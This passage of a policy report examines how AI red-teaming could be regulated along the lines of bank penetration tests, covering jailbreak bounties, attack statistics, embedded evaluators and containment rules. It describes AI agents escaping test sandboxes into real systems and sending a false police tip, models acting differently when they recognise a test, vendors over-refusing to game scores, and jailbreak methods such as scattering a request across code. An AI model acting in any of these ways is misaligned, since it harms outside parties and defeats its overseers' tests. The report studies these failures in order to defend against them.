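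Regulators can also raise the amount a developer pays for each weakness found. At £250,000 per weakness, the threshold for the secret test would rise from £5,000 to £25,000, and the developer with £20,000 repairs would fix everything. Regulators could also announce a short list as a minimum and keep the rest of the test secret, which would suit both kinds of developer. The central banks keep a TIBER-EU test secret from the blue team for much the same reason.

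### Security products that knew their attacker

Since 2019, MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has tested security products that watch a company's computers for signs of a break-in. MITRE imitates a known hacker group and records which moves each product detects. It announces the group beforehand, and vendors can adjust their products during the test. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls this a kind of open-book test.

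| Year | Vendors taking part | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Under 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

The hacker groups change every year, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable. But the test was still useful in 2022 and 2023, even though vendors knew their attacker in those years too, because the average product missed about a quarter of what it should have caught.

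In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. According to Techzine, some vendors worked to the scoring by setting their products to raise alerts for all kinds of harmless activity. No real company could use those settings, because the false alarms would overwhelm its security staff. Forrester, a research firm, considered that year's high scores unreliable.

The near-perfect average of 2025 is harder to interpret because the weaker vendors had left, as had some of the best known. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed in September that they were out too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). All three said they wanted to use the resources elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks (2025) also says it detected every technique in the two previous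 rounds without changing its configuration. If so, its score did not depend on special settings, and another perfect result would have taught it very little. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that vendors claiming 100% are probably showing only the flattering results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

An AI vendor could similarly make its chatbot refuse anything unusual during the test. Nasr and colleagues' results for PIGuard hint at this, since the filter also stopped Gemini from completing many ordinary tasks. A standard can guard against such over-refusal by including harmless requests in the test and counting refusals of them as failures. It can also require vendors to submit the product with the settings customers get.

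### Withheld test data

Another way to stop developers preparing for a test is to keep its questions secret. NIST launched a testbed called AITE in July 2026 that does this, though it isn't a red-teaming programme. Outside organisations give NIST non-public datasets, and the models developers submit are all tested on the same data and scored the same way. NIST (2026) says that withholding the data removes the risk that a developer has trained its model on the test. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

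Giving everyone the same test without letting anyone study it first is a good compromise for measurement, because the results are comparable. MLCommons does this with its jailbreak attacks.

Keeping the prompts secret only partly protects a red-team test. A developer that has never seen them still knows which kinds of attack people use, and can train against those. The hidden prompts are also a fixed set, so a buyer can't learn from them how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. If a tester sends the prompts to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, and will then know some of the prompts in the next test of its models. Giving the model to the tester avoids this, but a company may not want to hand over its most valuable product.

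Outsiders can't check a hidden test. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot the harmless requests in Chu's test only because Chu's team had published them. A sensible rule would be to use each set of prompts for a limited time, then publish it and replace it. Critics could then find its mistakes, though too late for the products already tested.

### When the model can recognise the test

A bank's defenders have to learn about a test from somebody, whereas an AI model can pick up the signs from the test itself. Here, a model "recognises" a test if it answers differently when the input looks like one. Developers have reported models that write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation, although it is less clear how much this changes what they do.

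Developers train models on examples of attacks and good refusals, many of which resemble public safety tests. Even if nobody cheats, a model may learn to be especially careful with any prompt in that style, including new ones. Withholding the test data wouldn't help, because a new prompt in a familiar style is still easy to recognise. The style could also make a model less careful, if it complies with a harmful request because the scenario looks fictional.

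Whether a model recognizes a test probably matters less when the tester plays a user who wants something forbidden. Real criminals also ask odd questions, invent stories and retry, so a model that refuses anything resembling red-teaming would refuse many of them too. Recognition matters more when the test environment is artificial. An agent that ignores planted instructions in a simulated office, with made-up colleagues and a dozen tidy emails, may still follow them in a real inbox.

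A developer can check for this with little effort by training a simple classifier to tell prompts in the standard test from real conversations with its own product. If the classifier usually succeeds, the model could presumably learn to do the same. The STAR map suggests that the classifier would often succeed, since topic alone separated many of the flagged conversations from the attacks.

The next step is to send the same requests in both styles. If planted instructions work in 2% of simulated inboxes and 9% of copies of real ones (with the private details changed), the standard test is missing most of the problem. Some of the gap might arise because real inboxes are longer and messier, so a careful tester would also lengthen the simulated ones and see whether the gap closed. A standard could require this comparison without prescribing any attacks.

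### An experiment that would separate the two

Nobody seems to have measured narrowing and preparation together on AI systems with human testers. The best design is to have matched teams attack the same system with and without a prescribed method. This is impossible with a bank, but a developer can copy a model and the product around it, so each team can start with an identical system that no other team has touched.

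Every team would first attack a practice system. The organisers would pair teams with similar results and toss a coin to decide which one follows a prescribed method, such as OWASP's manual with a standard brief. The other would get only the goals and the legal limits. Both would have the same access and the same number of hours. A judge would read each transcript without knowing which team wrote it and decide whether the team had reached the goal.

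The organisers should count the distinct weaknesses that each group finds as well as the share of goals that the average team reaches. If ten teams follow a prescribed method and ten choose their own, every team might find six weaknesses. The averages would then be the same even if the first group all found the same six and the second found 30 between them.

To measure preparation, the developer would then get two months with the prescribed method and a bonus for a good score, and new teams would attack the updated system. The shares of goals reached might look like this (the figures are invented):

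| | Before the developer prepares | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | 40% | 15% |
| Free method | 45% | 40% |

The five-point difference in the first column is the loss from narrowing. The developer's repairs then cut the free teams' success by five points, so some of the repairs are real. They cut the prescribed teams' success by 25 points, but 20 of those points reflect improvement only on the test. A buyer who saw only the top row would think the product had become much safer.

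The cost depends on how much teams' results vary. If the difference within a pair typically varies by about 20 points, the organisers would need roughly 32 pairs for a good chance of detecting a ten-point loss from narrowing. With two people per team working 40 hours each, that is 5,120 hours, or about £500,000 at £100 an hour. Measuring the effect of preparation would need more teams, because it compares two differences. A national AI institute could probably afford both. Finding willing developers might be harder, since participating companies would have to let the researchers publish how much of their progress on a standard test was real.

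## Whether the financial-sector model carries over to AI

CBEST and TIBER-EU are the obvious templates for regulating AI red-teaming without specifying the attacks in advance. Some of these central-bank rules would work for AI almost unchanged, but others assume a single organisation with security staff, known enemies and faults it can repair.

### The case for treating AI red-teaming as cyber red-teaming

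Sinha and colleagues, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. An AI product is mostly ordinary software around a model, and attackers take whichever way in is easiest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software doesn't imitate an attacker. To exploit the email assistant, for example, a scammer needs both a model that obeys planted text and software that passes strangers' emails to it.

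A review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams found that none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system or analysing it for vulnerabilities, which are routine steps for a cyber team.

AI teams could also borrow existing security practices such as written rules of engagement and agreed procedures for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues mention a flaw that let researchers extract a model's training data. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented that.

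Some researchers think that AI and software differ in kind. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and they fear that a cybersecurity framework will impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is an AI problem or a software problem. This reply works well for the email assistant, but less well for a chatbot that someone persuades to explain how to make a poison, because nobody has broken into a system and the victims are strangers. A bank has its own reasons to want an honest test, since it suffers if its payment system fails. A developer whose chatbot helps a poisoner may bear only a small part of the harm, and probably needs more outside pressure to test honestly.

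Harms that involve no attacker are a harder problem for the argument. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, separate intentional AI failures, such as data poisoning, from unintentional ones, such as discrimination and user error. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake, a threat-led test has no adversary to imitate.

Sinha and colleagues compare AI agents that act against their developers' intentions to malicious insiders. They wrote in 2025 that such systems seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, a judgement that is now out of date. The comparison is useful because CBEST already covers insiders, but it is incomplete. Testers can research a dishonest clerk's motives, whereas an agent may leave its test environment just because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

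NIST is considering splitting its main incident-response guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A similar split seems about right for red-teaming. Cyber red-teaming can supply the method where there is an attacker, but other harms need other tests.

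### A bank and a model compared

| Feature | Bank under TIBER-EU | AI model under red-teaming | Does the rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about attackers | Reports on the sector and on the bank | Developers' records of misuse, little on rare and severe harms | Needs changing |
| Defenders | Security staff who don't know about the test | Safeguards, and staff who watch for misuse | Transfers for the staff, needs changing for the model |
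| Help for testers | Leg-ups, with security controls left on | Tests with some safeguards switched off | Needs changing |
| Repairs | A remediation plan | Many weaknesses without a known fix | Needs changing |
| Reach of one fault | Mostly one bank | Every product that uses the model | Needs changing |
| Frequency | About every three years | New versions every few weeks | Fails |
| Supervision | A test manager from the authority | No equivalent | Could transfer, but nobody has the job |

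### Attackers and defenders

The ECB recommends that each country produce a report on the threats to its whole financial sector, ideally reviewed by the national intelligence agency. Companies that study individual banks then build on this report. AI has no threat reporting as developed as this. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often speculate about attackers without checking their guesses against evidence about real ones. Critics of jailbreak research also point out that some of the forbidden content can be found through a web search. The existing evidence about real attackers seems to be mostly about computer crime. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 Google report, among other work, to show that real attackers use AI for parts of their operations.

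Developers probably have better evidence about attacks than they share. Every attempt to jailbreak a hosted chatbot goes through the developer's servers, whereas a gang planning to rob a bank does much of its preparation out of the bank's sight. A national AI institute could pool anonymised records from several developers into a report like the central banks'.

A threat intelligence report on AI would have gaps. Developers receive no usage data from models that people download and run themselves. There is also no long record of AI-assisted pathogen attacks to learn from, and no one should wait for one to accumulate. In a TIBER test with three scenarios, only one can be based on something other than intelligence about known threats. For the most severe AI risks, most scenarios would have to be of that kind.

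The secrecy rule is easier to transfer. Heron, the imaginary bank, learns from its test how long its security staff take to notice an intruder. A chatbot's developer also has staff who review suspicious conversations and close accounts. Testers could open ordinary accounts, with only a small control team told about the test, and see when the staff close them. If a team needs 2,000 messages to break the chatbot and the staff close the account after 300, the attack success rate understates how well the product is protected, though a real attacker can open another account.

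Secrecy means something different for the model itself. Because a model may recognise a test, the testers have to make its surroundings realistic.

### Leg-ups and repairs

The ECB doesn't want banks to switch off security controls to help testers. AI developers often switch off safeguards because they want to know what a malicious user could do with the model. This is defensible because a successful attack spreads more easily in AI than in banking. After one gang breaks into a bank, the next still has to find its own way in or buy access, whereas a universal jailbreak posted online works for everybody until the developer reacts. Testing with the safeguards off approximates the situation after such a jailbreak becomes public.

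Suppose testers reach 6% of their goals with the filters on and 60% with them off. Publishing only the 6% would hide how much a universal jailbreak would release, while publishing only the 60% would make the product look worse than it currently is. A standard could let developers switch off any safeguards they like, as long as they run both tests and report which safeguards were on in each.

The repair stage is harder to carry over to AI. Every TIBER test ends with a plan for fixing what the testers found, but Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Cybersecurity has a few similar cases. Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks is insecure by design and too widespread to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones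 harder, and adds other layers of defence.

A remediation plan for the email assistant could do the same. The vendor may be unable to train the model never to obey planted text, but it can stop the assistant from showing links from strangers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A vendor that blocked ten prompt injections could then close ten entries, but the "prompt injection" class would stay open.

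Publishing a flaw is also harder if nobody can fix it. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Sinha and colleagues expect AI flaws to need longer, especially in models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### One model in many products, and a new one every few weeks

A weak helpdesk at Heron endangers Heron and the smaller banks that depend on it, while a weakness in a popular model reaches every product built on that model. TIBER-EU has a small version of this problem when several banks share one IT supplier, and the ECB allows those banks to take a test together. In a joint test, one control team leads, all parties use the same testers, and the number of scenarios grows with the number of parties.

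For AI, the equivalent would be one deep test of the model followed by a shorter test of each product. A hospital wouldn't have to repeat months of jailbreaking, but it would have to check whether its chatbot gives one patient another's records. A vendor could rely on the model's attestation, much as one country's authority relies on another's attestation. The attestation would have to specify the model version and safeguards, because changing either produces a different system.

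Testers working on a copy also don't need the approvals that a test on live payments requires. A team attacking a copy of a chatbot, cut off from real users and real data, can try one idea and then another five minutes later.

The three-year interval doesn't carry over to AI. The ECB chose it because the tests are expensive. If a developer releases a new version every six weeks, 26 versions will come out between one test and the next, and the results of a 14-month test will describe a model about ten versions old. It would make more sense to test each new version against every attack that has ever worked, and to have a team attack the newest version freely all year round.

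Testing a finished AI model may start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the most serious incident of 2026, which arose much earlier in development. A bank has no customers to harm before it opens, but a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public can, and the model can do damage during that time.

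### What the incidents of 2026 say about fixed rules

In 2026 several AI agents got out of their tests and into other people's systems. A column in SC Media summarises what the developers and a testing company disclosed about three of these episodes:

- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by an outside company. Two of the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed.
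- OpenAI reported that a model had attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The test environment had internet access although it was supposed to be isolated, and the name of the fictional target happened to match a real site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single faulty scenario.
- In one of OpenAI's internal tests, agents escaped from an isolated environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

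Developers have since disclosed more cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party. Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, but the count comes from the developers' own disclosures.

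In October the US government responded with ten voluntary practices, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (An executive order now requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The practices cover incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions during training or testing. CISA directs them particularly at agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

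The incidents are the best argument for fixing five parts of a test firmly.

1. Rules of engagement. TIBER-EU contracts should forbid testers to attack systems outside the scope or damage equipment without permission. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend giving agents clear instructions about their task and its limits. But in the Irregular case, the instructions were wrong, because they ruled out internet access that the model in fact had. A human tester who found real customers on a supposedly fictional website would probably stop and phone somebody. Testers can't count on an agent to do this, so they have to check every target before the run. They could also use the web addresses that internet standards reserve for testing, which nobody can own.

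2. Containment. The three agencies advise testers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, using machines once and discarding them, and permitting connections only to a short list of approved addresses. These measures work whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

3. Logging. Heron's testers log everything they do so that they can replay the attack later. An AI test also needs a record of the test environment, because a fault in it may come to light months afterwards. The SC Media column proposes recording the version of the environment, the network rules, the targets, the safeguards and the date of each run. Anthropic found about one bad run in every 47,000, which would have been very hard without records to search. The agencies also want the logs to be out of the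 agents' reach, according to the summary in The National Law Review.

4. Stop conditions. Heron's control team can halt the test, but it may hear from the testers only once a week. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, far too many for a weekly meeting. The agencies recommend shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. Before restarting, the developer should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

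5. Notification. The TechRadar piece reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that 72 days passed before anyone detected a false tip that one of Anthropic's models had sent to Philadelphia police. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, but the practices are voluntary. A standard should set a deadline in days. The SC Media column adds that a testing company should warn every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test.

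Unlike a list of attacks, these rules work just as well when developers read them in advance. Preparing for a containment rule improves containment, and knowing the log format doesn't help a model resist a jailbreak. The only real drawback is that tests are less realistic, since an agent without internet access may behave differently than it would with access. Testers can reduce this problem by building better imitations of the services an agent would normally use.

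The agencies' definition leaves a gap for red-teaming because they count an action as "instructed" if it results from an attacker's planted text. If a red team hijacked a copy of the email assistant and the copy then wrote to real customers, this would not count as a control incident, though it might break other rules. A red-teaming standard should treat this the same as the assistant writing to customers uninstructed, because the customers would get the same email.

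### Embedded evaluators and the missing test manager

AI has no counterpart to Heron's test manager, who can refuse to recognise a test that broke the rules. The closest equivalent is the promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need approval to publish.

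OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce, another evaluator, gets six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed questions, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

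Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators send examiners to banks, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet it pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and the two already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

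In some respects the evaluators can do more than CBEST's regulators. They can examine a model during training, and METR can publish its findings about a named company, whereas the Bank of England publishes only combined findings. Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work, which is a useful equivalent of the TIBER attestation's list of untested functions.

METR and Apollo have none of the regulatory powers behind CBEST. They can't make a developer widen a test or fix anything, and a developer that uses no evaluators doesn't lose a licence. A company that dislikes the results can presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

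A public authority could fill the gap without doing the testing itself. METR or Apollo would still attack the models and study the training, while the authority would approve the evaluators, validate the scope and refuse to recognise tests that left out the difficult parts. Developers would need a reason to want that recognition, as EU banks have under DORA. The EU's AI Office already receives a report on each model from developers that signed the Code of Practice. It could begin by asking to approve the scope before testing starts.

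## What a red team that finds nothing has shown

The vendor of the email assistant hires a red team, which sends the assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions and gets none past the safeguards. The vendor wants to stop paying the testers and tell customers that the product is secure. A standard must specify whether the team may stop there and what the vendor may claim. A public authority that approved AI tests would face the same questions whenever its evaluators found nothing.

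### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. Then:

chance that n attempts all fail = (1 − p)^n

If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and with a higher p a clean result would be rarer still. So 300 failures rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

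upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a red team records no successes in 30 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 10%. With 3,000 attempts, it is 0.1%. The limit is higher if the judge misses some successes. For example, if the judge catches only 84% of them, 300 attempts with no recorded success give a limit of 1.2% instead of 1%.

A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring when attempts take little effort. At a 1% success rate, a scammer who sent another 300 emails would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

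Testers' attempts are rarely independent either. Suppose the 300 emails are 30 variants each of ten ideas, and all the variants of an idea fail for the same reason. The team has then effectively made ten attempts, which puts the limit at about 26%. Testers should therefore report how many different ideas they tried as well as how many emails they sent.

### Attacks from outside the sample

The limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the 300. If the testers wrote every email in English, testing a million more English emails would reveal nothing about instructions in base64. Chouldechova and colleagues define a success rate relative to a distribution of requests, but a determined attacker looks for whatever that distribution leaves out. The instructions given to the testers narrow the distribution further.

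FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much the choice of attacks matters. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology.

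| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert-guided combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If each successful combination counts once, expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. A regulator with only the random results would have badly underestimated a skilled attacker.

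The zeros are still informative. With 1,000 random combinations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, well under the rates for the other two.

FAR.AI also reports that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 on Grok, about $278 on Gemini, and more than $14,200 on the two models where it found none. If $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, "more than $14,200" is too strong. By the rule of three, spending a sum without success shows only that the average cost is probably at least a third of that sum, or about $4,700 here. That is still about 17 times the cost for Gemini.

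### Estimating the kinds of attack nobody has tried

Testers could also try to estimate what they have missed. A method named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good does this for any collection that people can sort into kinds:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of items

When one item is removed from the collection, its kind is missing from the rest if it was the only one of its kind. The share of such items therefore estimates how often a new item would be of a kind not yet in the collection.

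Suppose the testers sort their 300 emails into kinds, such as fake invoices, encoded text and forged calendar invitations, and 15 kinds appear only once. The next email then has about a 5% chance of being a new kind. If only one kind appeared once, the chance would be about 0.3%, and the team would seem to have run out of ideas. A standard could treat such a low chance as a signal to bring in new testers.

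The method assumes that testers keep drawing from the same pool of ideas, however the earlier ones turned out. But a good red team drops ideas that fail and pursues those that nearly work, so the formula's estimate can mostly reflect the testers' habits. If a tester makes 300 attempts and tries every idea once, 300 kinds will appear once, and the formula will give a 100% chance of something new. If she tries every idea twice, no kind will appear once, and the formula will give zero, although she has just had 150 ideas in a row and may have plenty more.

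Even a correct estimate would apply only to the next attempt by the same testers. A scammer who learns that a kind of attack works could use it in every email, even if it made up only 0.1% of the testers' emails.

### Anthropic's bounty and its public challenge

In early 2025, Anthropic reported two tests of the same kind of safeguard, which looked secure in one test and broken in the other. The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, uses filters to check what a user sends and what the model writes. The tested versions block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or with chemical weapons alone.

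The first test was a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic gives the total as more than 3,000. None of their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

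A certifier who saw only this result would probably have approved the safeguard, despite two good reasons to hesitate. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on an error that let testers see up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the fault lay in the surrounding software. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a certifier of the whole product would have to count it.

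The testers also got some harmful information out. Nine reports had substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, since testers gained points by rephrasing questions harmlessly or getting the model to write very long answers. They add that somebody making a weapon needs help at many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the bounty's questions varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports had an answer to the easiest question, and four had an answer to the hardest.

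Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on them. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

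A certifier would have passed the system on the fifth day and failed it on the seventh. A failing result could also mislead, because the test conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real poisoner could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

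The results don't really contradict each other. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 4,720 hours of testing would find none about 28% of the time, so the bounty could have found none by luck. By the rule of three, finding none in 4,720 hours means that testers like these probably need at least 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and 3,700 is well above that. Because Anthropic changed the topic, the questions and the feedback between the tests, nobody can tell how much of the difference was luck.

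### Four later versions

Further testing exposed kinds of attack that these filters handled badly, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across a harmless-looking program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use innocent code names in its answer, so that the filter checking the answer alone saw nothing wrong. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, and then with cheaper versions. It ran a bounty on each system:

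| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

(A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of the eight questions.)

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because they made far fewer attempts than testers of the previous generation. At that generation's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, they would have found none in 198,000 attempts about 32% of the time. The high-risk weaknesses are slightly stronger evidence. Testers found one, while the old rate predicts 3.7, but a count that low would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

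The two-stage version is the most useful case for a certifier. Its bounty also produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with what Cunningham and colleagues call "substantial effort and automated tools". Only the attackers differed, so the bounty's clean result did not extend to experts.

### Measuring effort

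If skilled people can eventually break every system, it is more useful to measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

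The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in resistance to attack between model generations. This overstates the progress, because the figure comes from two systems, and other recent ones could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute attributes the difference mainly to how much work companies put into defences, and found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

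Times also depend heavily on the request and the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasts five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also gives times of about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'.

The 2026 figure is similar to the seven hours for biology. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The two figures cover different harms and don't form a trend. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the jailbreak, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

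The time taken to find one jailbreak is also a rough measure of the average time. If jailbreaks turn up at random moments during a search, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Several teams would have to attack the same system to narrow that range.

Measuring the time it takes to break a system works well when a red team finds nothing. Survival studies include patients who are still alive when the trial ends by recording that they lived at least that long. A red team that finds nothing in 40 hours can likewise report the time as "more than 40 hours", which does not imply that the system is secure.

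However, the report has to state whose hours it counts. Testers spent 1,736 hours in total attacking the production version of Anthropic's classifiers, but the person who found its one high-risk weakness needed only 30. The total includes the hours of everyone who found nothing. A criminal as skilled as the best tester will need closer to 30 hours, and an average one may never succeed.

### Pass marks, effort thresholds and no grade

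A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model needs a rule for turning such results into a yes or a no, and the simplest rule is a pass mark. In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests, of the kind a terrorist planning an attack might make, to 134 models. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and the other two "provisionally passed". The group wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test.

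A pass mark that 132 of 134 models miss doesn't help a buyer choose among them. The two passes are also hard to interpret. If those models gave no useful answer to any of the 627 requests, the rule of three would put their true rate of useful answers below about 0.5%, but only for requests phrased in the same way. Phrasing mattered a great deal. Models gave usable answers to just under 2% of requests from a self-declared terrorist, but to 16.9% of those from a self-declared safety researcher. A pass also covers only the version tested, and all 13 models that had their safeguards stripped out failed.

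FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a more modest pass mark, and probably a better one. It lists attacks that any leading model should withstand because they are public and other developers already block them. FAR.AI calls it a floor and accepts that a model meeting it may still be insecure. A regulator therefore has good grounds to refuse a model that fails, but not to approve one that passes.

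A pass mark also gives vendors a reason to retake the test. Suppose a product passes if 300 attacks all fail, and each attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The product will pass about 22% of the time. A vendor that can take the test five times and publish the best result will pass at least once about 71% of the time, without fixing anything. The standard should make vendors report every run of the test.

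An effort threshold would instead require that skilled testers spend a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the rule of three, they would test for three times the average effort the regulator wants to guarantee. To show that a universal jailbreak takes at least 100 hours on average, they would have to spend 300 hours without finding one, which costs about £30,000 at £100 an hour. Showing an average of at least 1,000 hours would cost about £300,000. If the developer changes the safeguards partway through, the count has to restart from zero.

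Under TIBER-EU, the ECB can leave a test ungraded because the bank is already operating and will continue to operate whatever the testers find. A regulator who has to approve a release can't leave the test ungraded unless somebody else makes the decision.

Each rule gives developers and testers different reasons to cheat or to work hard:

| Rule | Developer's incentive | Tester's incentive |
|---|---|---|
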